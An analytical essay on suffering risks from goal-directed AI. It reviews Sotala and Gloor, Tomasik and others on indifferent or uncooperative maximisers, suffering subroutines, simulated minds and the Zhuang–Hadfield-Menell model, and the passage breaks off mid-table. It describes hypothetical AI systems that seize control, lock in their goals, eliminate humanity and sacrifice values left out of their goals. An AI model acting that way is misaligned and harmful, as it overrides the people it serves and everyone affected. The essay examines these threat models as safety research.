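# Suffering risks from goal-directed systems that disregard other value systems

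## What is the worry, and where does it come from?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of an outcome that contains severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines the term this way in examining how a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, might affect the amount of suffering in the universe. In one of the scenarios the paper describes, a powerful machine causes vast suffering without being cruel. It pursues its own goal, gives no weight to what anyone else values, and produces suffering because the suffering helps with the goal or because avoiding it would make the goal harder to achieve. The goal may even be a kind one, such as making the universe as happy as possible.

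"Astronomical" is close to literal here. The paper cites one estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds and another that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If one in a billion of the minds around one such star were miserable, there would be 10^16 miserable minds. Both estimates assume technology that nobody has. The largest numbers also depend on digital minds, which would run on computers, and philosophers disagree about whether such minds are possible.

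### How it differs from extinction

Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Most early writing on superintelligence treated human extinction as the worst case. Sotala and Gloor argue that a future could be worse than an empty universe, which would contain nothing good but also no suffering. They start with individuals, citing a survey of hospital patients with severe illness in which a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were mostly imagining these conditions rather than experiencing them, as Sotala and Gloor concede, and the step from one patient to a whole civilisation is an analogy. Still, the survey supports the modest claim that extinction need not be the worst outcome.

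The paper distinguishes three kinds of bad future:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population at some point in time goes through hellish suffering, and the population is so large that this fraction alone outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a net suffering outcome, at some point in time, more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than have lives filled mostly with happiness.
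- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same imbalance holds across everyone who will ever live.

In a civilisation of 10^20 minds where one in a million lives in torment, 10^14 minds are tormented. This is an astronomical suffering outcome, although happy minds outnumber tormented ones by about a million to one. If a disaster then made most of the population miserable for a century before a long recovery, that century would be a net suffering outcome, but the recovery could keep the whole history from being a pan-generational net suffering outcome. The two "net" categories are based on how many minds suffer, regardless of how severely. As worded, they also set no minimum population, so a village with more miserable than contented inhabitants would be a net suffering outcome. They identify s-risks only when combined with the astronomical scale in the general definition.

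### Goals, power and compassion

A goal-directed system chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal, across many different circumstances. A maximiser is a goal-directed system for which more of what it pursues is always better. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could use any extra matter or time to make more of them.

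Such a system would tend to keep its goal and gather resources. It evaluates every plan by its present goal, including plans to change that goal, so it will usually rank those plans badly. For this reason, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that the first AI able to beat its competitors and lock in its goals could set the course of the future for a very long time. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, adds that settling space would help achieve almost any goal, because most resources are there.

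Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. A world government or a superintelligence without rivals could be one. A singleton with good values could prevent almost any suffering outcome, which explains the "cure" in the title of the 2017 paper, but nobody could stop one with bad values. This is the reason for the interest in alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that match human intentions or values.

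Some people expect the problem to solve itself, because a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover the moral truth and act on it. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gives two replies. He doubts that there is a moral truth to discover. And if there is one, a machine could know it without being moved by it, much as plenty of brilliant people eat meat while knowing what the animals go through. The second reply seems to me-

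rit more weight, since it works even if the first one fails. Its weak spot is the view, which some philosophers hold, that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being moved at all to avoid it. On that view the meat-eaters either feel some pull or don't really believe that they are doing wrong.

The worry also draws on how empathy arose in humans. Sotala and Gloor point out that humans evolved it for reasons that may not apply to a singleton, which would have no strategic need to get along with anybody. Tomasik traces human empathy partly to parental impulses and partly to trade, and he allows that some such pressures probably act on any technologically advanced civilisation, but a lone machine has neither children nor trading partners. These accounts give a reason not to expect compassion to come automatically with intelligence. They don't establish how likely a machine is to lack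 it, because its designers could still build it in.

### Four attitudes

A machine without compassion is not yet a cruel machine, and "it doesn't care" can describe several quite different systems.

A hostile system has suffering among its aims. Gloor gives the example of an AI that religious fundamentalists build in order to punish sinners.

An indifferent system gives no weight to either causing or preventing suffering. A paperclip maximiser would use workers that suffer if they were slightly more efficient, and would replace them once workers that don't suffer became more efficient.

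A partial system gives weight only to humans, or to minds that are humanlike enough. Suppose its task is to cure human diseases, and it simulates millions of years of animal evolution to find a drug. If the simulated animals can suffer, the system gives their suffering no weight.

An uncooperative system gives no weight to other value systems (the standards by which other people, groups or machines rank outcomes), even if it counts all suffering. For example, an AI that maximises happiness minus suffering might settle space with robots that suffer, because the happiness lost by waiting for a design that suffers less would outweigh the robots' suffering. Many people would find that trade monstrous, but the AI's goal would give their objection no weight.

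Partial and uncooperative systems are easy to mix up. A partial system leaves out some of the beings who suffer, whereas an uncooperative one leaves out other people's standards for judging the result. The attitudes can also overlap. The simplest paperclip maximiser, for example, is both indifferent and uncooperative. The distinction still matters because it affects what a designer should change. Adding a concern for suffering would improve an indifferent system, but the happiness maximiser already has that concern.

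A more common classification sorts s-risks by how the harm comes about. Agential s-risks come from intentional harm, incidental ones are side effects of pursuing something else, and natural ones arise without any agent's involvement. These categories fit the four attitudes badly. The profile *‘S-risks’*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists indifference to other groups alongside hatred under intentional harm, yet it gives factory farming as an example of a side effect. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* attributes factory farming more to expedience and indifference than to malice. This seems right, since farmers and shoppers mostly want cheap meat and have no wish for the animals to suffer.

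The idea that disaster does not require malice is familiar in the wider study of AI risk. The central thesis of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor an explicit intention to harm. The paper is about extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment, however, and it takes a further argument to show that an AI could fill space with suffering.

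### From Tomasik's essay to the 2017 paper

Tomasik began his essay in December 2011 and revised it until July 2019. It is mainly about space colonisation, with AI as one possible coloniser. He lists the spread of wild animals to other planets, simulations that contain sentient beings, suffering subroutines (parts of a larger computation that can suffer) and "black swans", which are sources of suffering nobody has thought of. Much of this could happen under human control. He then asks whether a paperclip maximiser might reduce suffering, since it would wipe out any alien wildlife in its path. He answers "maybe", but adds that a generally intelligent one would need science, experiments and a large workforce, any of which might involve suffering.

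Gloor turned this into a question about AI design. His paper came out of the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity whose beginnings the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page dates to July 2013. He sorts outcomes by how far the builders controlled the AI's goal:

- Type I, controlled AI gone bad: the builders install exactly the goal they wanted, and the goal is a bad one. The AI may care only about humanlike minds (anthropocentrism), punish an outgroup (retributivism), maximise something like happiness with no regard for other value systems (uncooperative), or hand every living person a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there ("libertarianism regarding computations").
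- Type II, near misses: the builders aim well and make a mistake. The AI may fill space with beings in conditions that were meant to be good for them and are in fact bad ("miserable creatures"), or it may have decent concerns and faulty basic assumptions ("black swans" again).
- Type III, uncontrolled AI: nobody intended the goal. Suffering then comes from subroutines, from simulations of evolutionary history, or from war with other expanding civilisations.

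The uncooperative system is in the first group, and its builders have made no technical error. The ordinary indifferent system, the paperclip maximiser, is among the failures of control in the third group.

The 2017 paper reorganises the material. It first describes two outcomes that a well-designed singleton could prevent: competition that rewards misery, for instance if anxious workers turn out to be the most productive, and technology that gives cruel people more power to hurt. It then lists the routes by which a superintelligence could itself cause suffering:

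- Suffering subroutines, through anthropocentrism, indifference or uncooperativeness.
- Mind crime, the mistreatment of sentient beings inside simulations, through anthropocentrism, indifference, extortion or libertarianism regarding computations.
- Flawed realisation, in which the AI's goal gets human values mostly right but contains a flaw that drastically changes the result.

Sotala and Gloor list uncooperativeness under subroutines but not under mind crime. They give no reason for this, and it is hard to think of one. A happiness maximiser in a hurry could run painful simulations as readily as it could build suffering robots, and Gloor had already mentioned that a more cooperative AI could offer to run fewer or coarser simulations.

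The two papers should not count as independent findings, because Gloor is an author of both and the 2017 section on what a superintelligence might cause reprints material from the 2016 report. Neither paper estimates the probability of the uncooperative route, and the later one describes the requirements for consciousness and suffering as an unresolved problem. The claim began as a possibility that a few people arrived at by reasoning, without experimental evidence.

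### What the term covers now

Current writers do not all mean the same thing by "s-risk". The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, from late 2025, keeps the 2017 standard, which compares an s-risk with all the suffering that has existed on Earth. It adds that a dystopia such as a global dictatorship would qualify only if it caused suffering on an astronomical scale, for example by spreading to other planets.

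In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call s-risks a special class of existential risks. That does not quite fit the 2017 definition. The civilisation with 10^14 tormented minds and a million times as many happy ones contains an astronomical amount of suffering, but it may have fulfilled most of its potential.

Under the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, the suffering must be significant relative to the long-term future as a whole. The organisation's attention has since moved some way from the 2017 list. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its purpose as addressing worst-case risks from advanced AI. The organisation's plans for 2026 centre on malicious personas in language models and on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. The research agendas in the review do not include by-product suffering, which arises from the means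 a system uses and is not part of its goal.

How likely s-risks are depends heavily on how they are defined. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, simply because there may be many more individuals. It notes that people often use the term for outcomes worse than extinction, which it guesses are much less likely than extinction.

### One future, two verdicts

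Judging whether an outcome is worse than extinction requires deciding how to weigh suffering against happiness. Classical utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness.

Suppose that a future contains 10^20 happy lives and 10^18 miserable ones, and that each miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good. The value of this future is H − kS, where H is the number of happy lives, S is the number of miserable ones, and k is the weight given to suffering. A classical utilitarian sets k at 1 and gets 9.9 × 10^19, which is far better than an empty universe. At k = 100 the total is zero, the same as an empty universe, and anyone who gives suffering more weight than that would prefer the universe empty. On the strictest suffering-focused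 views, no finite k is large enough, because no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering.

Sotala and Gloor describe four intuitions that lead people towards suffering-focused views. One is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Another is that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people, so the 10^20 happy lives add little, while the 10^18 miserable ones still count against the future. A third is that nothing can counterbalance torture. The fourth, found in the traditions of Epicurus and Buddhism, is that happiness is the absence of suffering, which implies that an empty universe is no worse than one full of happy people.

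These views have drawbacks. The paper itself cites the philosopher Hilary Greaves on how hard it is to turn the second intuition, that creating happy people is neutral, into an acceptable theory. The strictest view implies that an empty universe is better than a nearly perfect one with a single tortured inhabitant, which many people will take as a reason to reject it.

Both sides would prefer the same future without the misery, but they disagree about what they would give up to prevent it. According to Sotala and Gloor, classical utilitarians would want to avoid astronomical and net suffering outcomes but might accept them for the sake of even more happiness, and would reject pan-generational net suffering under all circumstances. The last claim needs qualifying, because that category depends on the number of unhappy lives, while a utilitarian also considers how intense the happiness and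 suffering are. If slightly more than half of all lives were mildly unhappy and the rest were blissful, total happiness could still exceed total suffering.

Tomasik's best-known number is his personal estimate of a roughly 70% probability that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces, leaving aside any compromise between value systems. The estimate covers only suffering, so a classical utilitarian could accept it and still want to colonise space, expecting the happiness to outweigh the suffering. A machine that maximised happiness minus suffering could reach the same conclusion, and nothing in its goal would lead it to consult anyone who weighs suffering differently.

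## How could a system with no interest in suffering produce a great deal of it?

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has taken over Earth and sends its first probes to another star. Before it can make paperclips there, it needs machines that can mine, build and repair under unfamiliar conditions. It also needs research in physics, chemistry and computing, and forecasts of what it may encounter, including other civilisations. Some of the systems that do this work may be minds that can suffer, and the maximiser's goal gives it no reason to avoid using them. It then does the same at star after star, so any suffering grows with the number of settlements.

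The argument depends on every one of those steps. If computers cannot host minds, or if minds are poorly suited to work such as running a mine, most of the predicted suffering would not occur. The jobs these minds would do are a good place to begin, because a suffering worker and a suffering simulation would exist for different reasons.

### Workers

In programming, a subroutine is a packaged set of instructions for one task. Tomasik's essay *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, on the website Reducing Suffering, uses the word for any working part of a larger whole, such as a footballer in a team. He says that people who talk about suffering subroutines usually mean parts too simple to speak up for themselves. Sotala and Gloor also use the term for worker robots and software agents, some of which could be quite sophisticated.

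Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, imagines an AI that has eliminated humanity and is staffed by robots of many shapes, virtual scientists, and digital engineers who plan the settlement of the solar system and keep the AI's helpers under control. The robots that build its factories face tasks that nobody can script in advance. If they navigate and avoid danger with algorithms similar to those of animals, Tomasik thinks it plausible that they would feel something like stress or fear when things went wrong.

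A helper robot's feelings need not match an animal's. A good one would risk itself for the AI's goal without hesitation, and its designer might switch off its fear before a dangerous job. Tomasik suspects that some distress would remain, since a robot that feels nothing when it loses its head might still be distressed at failing in its task. This is a guess about minds nobody has built, but it gives a designer reason to check for other distress after removing bodily pain.

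How a whole system feels is also a poor guide to how its parts feel. Tomasik borrows a thought experiment in which the citizens of China imitate a brain by passing messages over telephones. The imitated brain could be happy and relaxed while the citizens are tired and miserable. A superintelligence could likewise be content, or feel nothing, while its components suffer.

### Simulations

Simulated minds, whose mistreatment Bostrom calls "mind crime", would serve a different purpose, which is to find things out. As Sotala and Gloor describe it, an AI might simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them in various situations to study psychology or sociology, and destroy them afterwards. It might also replay the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent life arises and whether to expect company. Tomasik adds simulated wars, in which an AI plays out many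 possible battles before choosing a strategy. (A system might also create suffering minds as a threat, but that requires an opponent.)

A worker would feel pain because pain helps it do its job, whereas a simulated creature would feel pain because the creature under study does. An engineer can look for a worker that does the same job without pain, but removing pain from a simulated gazelle may produce wrong results about how gazelles evolve. The only way to avoid the suffering may be to run a coarser simulation, or none at all.

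Tomasik (2014) discusses how coarse a simulation could be and still be useful. Without shortcuts, simulating a planet exactly seems to take more matter and energy than the planet contains, so an AI with billions of planets at its disposal could simulate at most billions of worlds. It would have to simplify, and ecologists already get reasonable results from models that contain nothing resembling an individual animal's mind. On the other hand, some systems may be too complex for simple models to predict, and an AI that simplifies would probably keep the detail in the parts that matter most to the result, which in a study of alien life are the organisms. If simulation fails, the AI could turn to physical experiments, which might involve living creatures.

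Tomasik estimates the suffering from each of these sources, using numbers he calls made up. In arbitrary units, a typical uncontrolled AI causes 20 units of suffering through robot workers, virtual scientists and its own internal parts, and 80 through laboratory experiments and explorations of possible minds. He adds a tentative 10 for strange behaviour, such as devoting all its resources to a search for some physical trick with an enormous gain, and 100 for the chance that the AI finds a way to make the universe larger or longer-lasting. The figures aren't evidence about any future AI, but they show that the person who has written most about the problem attributes less than a tenth of the total to its best-known image, the miserable robot worker.

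### What pain is for

Sotala and Gloor argue from evolution that a superintelligence's workers might suffer. Something like pain occurs in a wide variety of animals, and they cite a US National Research Council committee which held that people should consider at least all vertebrates capable of it. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. Since evolution produced it, they suggest, pain might be the simplest way to guide behaviour, and a superintelligence might adopt it for the same reason.

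Pain might be hard to do without, but its presence in animals is limited evidence that an engineered system would need it. Evolution can only modify existing animals, whereas an engineer can start from scratch. Fish and people both feel pain, but they may have inherited it from a shared ancestor rather than evolved it separately. Pain in animals more distantly related to vertebrates would be better evidence that it is hard to do without, but their capacity to suffer is the most disputed.

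A simple reflex doesn't require suffering. When a robot arm touches something hot, a temperature reading can cross a threshold and trigger a motor that pulls the arm back. Pain in animals also interrupts whatever the animal is doing, competes with hunger and curiosity, changes what the animal will do next time, and persists until the damage heals. A robot on an unfamiliar planet could benefit from a signal that does all of those things.

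This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to replace pain with a painless signal. A robot may perform worse if the signal serves only some of pain's functions, but if it serves all of them, some philosophers will say it is pain, because they define mental states by the role they play in a system. Tomasik cites Alvarado and colleagues (2002), who argue that emotion may be central to intelligence, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who remarked that an embodied robot would do well to have artificial emotions. Even if they are right about what the robot needs to compute, it remains an open question whether it would feel anything.

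Sotala and Gloor use the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's account of emotions to describe a darker possibility. Negative emotions push an animal towards one fairly specific response. Fear makes it flee, anger makes it attack, and disgust makes it get rid of something. Positive emotions have looser effects. Joy leads to play, which over time builds physical strength, knowledge and friendships. A superintelligence that runs a command economy and aims to stay in charge would have a use for workers with fixed responses to trouble, but it may have little use for workers who build up strength or friendships of their own. It could end up with a population that feels fear and disgust but almost no joy.

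The argument is stronger for miners than for scientists. A virtual scientist has to explore and learn, and on Fredrickson's account positive emotions help with both. Sotala and Gloor grant that the AI would value knowledge where it helps with the job. The argument also assumes that an artificial worker would need to feel emotions as well as have the functions they serve.

The main reply comes from the philosopher David Pearce, who has argued that minds could run on "gradients of bliss". Such a mind would never suffer, but damage would make it less happy, and it would act to become happier again. The idea relies on the fact that choosing between options only requires comparing them. If a worker rates three outcomes at −10, −1 and 0, adding 20 to each gives 10, 19 and 20, which keeps the order and the gaps the same.

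The same holds for much of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the rate at which the system discounts each later step. Adding a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends raises the value of every course of action by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ).

Every option gains the same amount, so the best option stays the best. But if the task can end, an agent that collects a positive reward at every step has a reason to prolong it. The designer can correct this by adding c / (1 − γ) to the reward for finishing, which is the value the extra rewards would have had if the task had continued forever.

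So a mind that scores every outcome with a positive number can make the same choices as one that uses negative numbers, but it may not feel any better. If suffering depends on how far outcomes fall short of what a mind expects, adding 20 to every score raises the expectation as much as the outcome, and the suffering may stay the same. Pearce's proposal requires a theory of which physical or computational differences make a state pleasant or unpleasant, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

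A system indifferent to suffering, such as a paperclip maximiser, would not try to find out whether its workers could do their jobs without pain. It would choose between painful and painless designs only by the resources they required, whereas a designer with even a slight concern for its workers would choose the painless one whenever both required about the same.

### Which parts could suffer?

Some theories of consciousness hold that experience requires living tissue. If they are right, a digital workforce could not suffer, however much its programs resembled a brain, and an indifferent system could cause suffering only through living beings, for example by using animals in its laboratories. Computational functionalism holds instead that the right kind of computation is enough for experience. This makes digital suffering possible but leaves open which kinds of computation would produce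 it.

One well-known candidate is global workspace theory, which describes a mind as many specialised processes that compete to place information in a workspace shared by all of them. A robot that combines vision, memory and planning might have such a workspace, while a routine that sorts a list of numbers would not. However, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that some philosophers take the theory as an account of access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, which a robot could have without feeling anything.

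A related dispute is whether the parts of a mind that cannot report on themselves can be conscious. Some philosophers hold that the ability to report or deliberately use a mental state is part of what makes it conscious, which would exclude most low-level subroutines. Others accept the possibility of "hidden qualia", experiences that occur in a brain or machine without being available to the part that speaks. Tomasik leans towards the second view and mentions the network of nerves in the human gut, which might have some slight consciousness of its own without the person ever knowing.

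The problem would be considerably smaller under more demanding accounts of suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite Metzinger's *Suffering* (2016) for the idea that suffering may need a specific kind of self-model, a representation that a system has of itself. On such an account, simple sorting routines would not suffer, however many were running, but a virtual scientist that tracks its own knowledge, plans and failures still might.

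At the other extreme, Tomasik sees no sharp line between humans and simple programs. He considers twenty programs that write in turn to the same region of a disk. Each "wants" its own pattern to stay there, and each of the first nineteen is frustrated when the next one writes. He suggests that, for anyone who cares a lot about suffering subroutines, a civilisation's total computing might predict its suffering better than how kindly it treats its more advanced minds. A utopia full of simulated people might even contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies of paperclip factories, because human brains have such complicated parts.

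Tomasik is undecided about how much such programs matter, and his own example gives a reason for doubt. He points out that one could equally describe all twenty programs as wanting the disk to hold some pattern or other, a wish that is always fulfilled. The number of frustrated wishes therefore depends on how we describe the programs, which makes it an unreliable measure of anything they might feel.

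Sotala and Gloor conclude that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent system is to run large numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a more sophisticated mind, it will be a rarer by-product, but not necessarily a negligible one, because the tasks that require the most flexible thinking may also require the most sophisticated minds.

Research on existing machines has not settled the matter. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports that a team of neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers compared current systems with six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate, though the team thought future systems could meet the criteria. It also mentions a minority argument that some language-based agents may already satisfy global workspace theory. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes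 an early attempt to combine evidence across rival theories. In that model, the evidence for consciousness is strong in chickens and very strong in humans, while the evidence against it in large language models is "not decisive". These assessments all concern consciousness, and a conscious machine might still be incapable of suffering.

### Would efficiency remove the suffering?

Even if suffering workers are possible, they may be inefficient. In *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, West (2017) argues more generally that people are lazy and not evil, so we should expect future suffering only where it saves somebody effort. He adds that the most efficient solutions to problems don't seem to involve suffering, so people will move towards methods without it as technology improves.

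His main example is factory farming. People keep animals in terrible conditions because this is currently an easy way to get food they like. If growing meat from cells becomes cheaper, people will abandon factory farming out of the same laziness. Sotala and Gloor, who report this argument, add that industrialisation reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour as machines became more effective.

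Pessimists also use factory farming as evidence, since the search for efficiency produced it. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012. They also point out that advances in seafaring made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which sent close to 12 million Africans into slavery. In both cases technology increased the suffering before anything reduced it, and on farms the reduction is still mostly a forecast. *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering*, a later reply to West, rejects this popular reason for optimism without claiming that progress is bad.

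So the farming example only partly supports each side. Efficiency can add or remove suffering, depending on whether the method that becomes cheapest is painful. Which effect comes first, and how long it lasts, depends on the technology.

The analogy is also imperfect in a way that favours West. A farmer who wants eggs has to start with a hen, and hens evolved the capacity to feel pain. An AI that designs its own workers does not have to start with a design that includes this capacity. It would be in the farmer's position only if it adopted an existing design, for instance by copying human brains into software or using learning methods that closely resemble those of animals. That could easily happen early on, when a working design is available and a better one would take time to develop.

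The analogy also makes an indifferent system look safer than it is. West's argument is about people, who usually dislike cruelty a little even when they tolerate it. Given two equally cheap ways to produce meat, most shoppers would presumably choose the one without the suffering. An indifferent system has no such preference, so only West's claim about which methods are efficient applies to it, and that claim is the least certain part of his case. West does not consider his argument a conclusive answer to concerns about s-risks. According to Sotala and Gloor, he accepts that the desire for efficiency could still lead to vast suffering, for example in game worlds whose computer-controlled characters are sentient.

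Tomasik disagrees with West more about research than about factories. In his 2011 essay, he expects a paperclip maximiser to need laboratory experiments and a large, possibly sentient workforce. In 2014, however, he allows that a finished factory might be monotonous, with simple machines repeating fixed steps, few accidents and no hunger or predators. It might need only a few intelligent supervisors, and molecular manufacturing might not require anything we would recognise as a factory.

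He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who takes the idea further. Human consciousness accompanies novel tasks that need slow, focused attention, and an experienced driver on a familiar road can manage mostly without it. A superintelligence that has mastered everything might find it efficient to eliminate consciousness. Tomasik sympathizes with the general point but expects exceptions. The AI would presumably devote at least a few planets' worth of computing to science, technology, strategy and preparing for a possible alien invasion, all of which involve new problems.

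If he is right, most of the matter in a paperclip maximiser's territory might hold no minds, but the small remainder might still hold an enormous number of them. The comparison also depends on the goal. Paperclips can sit in a heap once they are made, but a system that values some complicated, ongoing computation would need to keep thinking indefinitely.

### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people about digital minds in general in February and March 2025. It is the closest study available, as no survey has covered how a paperclip maximiser would treat its workers. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds; 18 people working in AI research or policy; 20 academics from philosophy, cognitive science and other fields; seven professional forecasters; and four people who claimed no specific expertise.

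Participants gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that somebody will eventually create one. The median probability that somebody will have done so was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many mentioned that a catastrophe might come first, so their figures would be higher if they assumed no catastrophe.

Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long after its creation digital minds would match the total welfare capacity of various numbers of humans. Welfare capacity means the capacity to benefit or suffer harm. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected much slower growth. Even excluding those who answered "never", the mean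 for a trillion was almost 500 years.

One participant reasoned that ten years could be enough to create a trillion digital minds. The participant estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. If a digital mind needs the same, a trillion of them need 10^27 operations per second. The computing power used to train AI and the efficiency of its algorithms were both growing several-fold each year, so that much effective computing might already exist when the first digital mind arrives.

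Fifty-two people rated the overall welfare they expected these minds to have on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. The median was 5 and the mean 4.4. Twenty per cent expected the overall balance to be negative. The optimists thought designers might build digital minds to be happy, happy minds might be more productive or easier to sell, and a digital mind might be able to change its own unpleasant states. The pessimists mentioned neglect of welfare in design, boring work, mistreatment by users and painful training. Most participants expected only a small share of welfare, good or bad, to occur before deployment (the median estimate was 10%), but some thought training could contain most of the intense experiences.

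The respondents also disagreed about whether people would create these minds on purpose. The median estimate was that 37% would be created intentionally, but few respondents firmly held a middle view. One large group expected almost none to be intentional, and another expected almost all to be. By-product suffering is much easier to imagine if the first group is right, since a builder who doesn't know a system is conscious has no reason to check how it feels.

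The survey's mildly optimistic average doesn't apply well to an indifferent superintelligence. The median participant expected companies to produce 65% of digital minds, and several of the participants' reasons for hope depend on there being human designers or customers. Neglect of welfare and painful training would be just as much of a concern if a superintelligence made the minds. Even if overall welfare were positive, a large enough population could still contain an astronomical amount of suffering. Caviola and Saad also acknowledge that their sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

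The survey counted only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, so its published medians leave out the simple parts that people usually mean by suffering subroutines. One participant objected that simpler minds could appear earlier and multiply so fast that their total capacity would rival humanity's within a year or two.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* describes a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 were 25–30%. More recently, the philosophers Claudia Passos-Ferreira and David Chalmers surveyed 247 people recruited through two consciousness conferences in 2025. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that 6% of them selected current AI systems as a group with some conscious members, and 39% selected future AI systems. These figures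 are not directly comparable with the 90% of Caviola and Saad's participants, because Caviola and Saad asked how probable it is that digital minds are possible, while Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked people to tick the groups that contain conscious members, with no option for the undecided. Neither result is evidence about whether digital minds would suffer.

Philosophers who take the possibility seriously have mostly based their arguments on what is at stake. Caviola and Saad cite Dung (2023) among those concerned that digital minds would suffer if people went on treating AI systems as mere tools. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, quotes a suggestion by Saad and Bradley (2022) that digital suffering could quickly swamp other suffering. The overview adds that the number of digital minds alone may understate the problem, because electronic circuits are so much faster than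 neurons that a digital mind could conceivably live through many lifetimes in a few hours.

### Multiplying the links

A rough calculation shows how the steps combine. The expected number of minds in severe suffering around one star at a given moment is

P × N × C × S,

where P is the probability that digital minds are possible, N is the number of adaptable workers and simulated creatures running at that moment, C is the share of them that are conscious if digital minds are possible, and S is the share of the conscious ones in severe suffering.

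The values below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The high value for P matches the median in Caviola and Saad's survey. The values for N are tiny fractions of the 10^25 minds that one star could supposedly support, on the assumption that most of the settlement is mechanical. The middle values give 5 × 10^11 minds, about sixty times the number of people alive today. The last two columns show the result when one value changes and the others stay at their middle values.

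| Unknown | Low | Middle | High | Result with low value | Result with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: digital minds are possible | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^11 |
| N: workers and simulated creatures | 10^15 | 10^18 | 10^21 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^14 |
| C: share that are conscious | 10^−8 | 10^−4 | 1 | 5 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^15 |
| S: share of those in severe suffering | 10^−3 | 10^−2 | 10^−1 | 5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^12 |

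The requirements for a machine to be conscious change the result most, by a factor of a hundred million. The size of the workforce changes it by a factor of a million, the share in severe suffering by a hundred, and the probability that digital minds are possible by only nine. This order depends on the width of the ranges, and another writer could reasonably choose different ones. But the possibility of digital minds, which gets much of the public argument, has little effect on the total unless one is almost certain that they are impossible.

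The unknowns depend on one another, though the calculation treats them as independent. If very simple programs can suffer, N should include far more of them, though each might matter much less. The low values also leave out the possibility that S is exactly zero for the whole workforce, which would be the case if painless workers use fewer resources than suffering ones at every task. The workforce would then add no suffering, whatever its size. Any conscious creatures in the system's simulations would still suffer whenever an accurate result required it.

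## When does leaving a value out of a goal lead to its sacrifice?

Leaving a value out of a goal is more likely to lead to its sacrifice when the things left out compete for resources with the things the goal includes, and when the system can redirect more of those resources towards its goal. A chess program and a paperclip maximiser both have goals that leave out nearly everything people value. Playing against the chess program harms nobody, but people usually predict that the paperclip maximiser would destroy those things, so the omission alone can't explain the harm.

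### An incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines this question with a mathematical model. A person cares about L features of the world (attributes) and always prefers more of each. The person builds a robot to improve the world but can include only some of the attributes in its goal. The robot then changes the world step by step, raising those attributes as far as it can.

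The sacrifice of omitted attributes depends mostly on two further assumptions. The first is that the attributes compete for a limited resource, such as matter, time, money or attention, so raising one leaves less for the others. The second is that each attribute has a minimum level below which it cannot fall.

The paper's first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at the lowest possible value. This is because if an omitted attribute were still above that value, lowering it a little would free resources for an attribute in the goal, so the robot would keep making changes.

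Suppose a robot has a budget of 100, and its goal counts a factory's output but not the welfare of everyone who lives and works around the factory. The person who built the robot values both goods, with diminishing returns: v units of either are worth 100 × (1 − 2^(−v/25)). The first 25 units are worth 50, and each further 25 units add half as much as the previous 25.

| Output (counted) | Welfare (uncounted) | Total value to the person |
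|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 137.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 75 | 25 | 137.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 93.8 |
| 125 | −25 | −3.1 |
| 150 | −50 | −201.6 |
| 200 | −100 | −1,400.4 |

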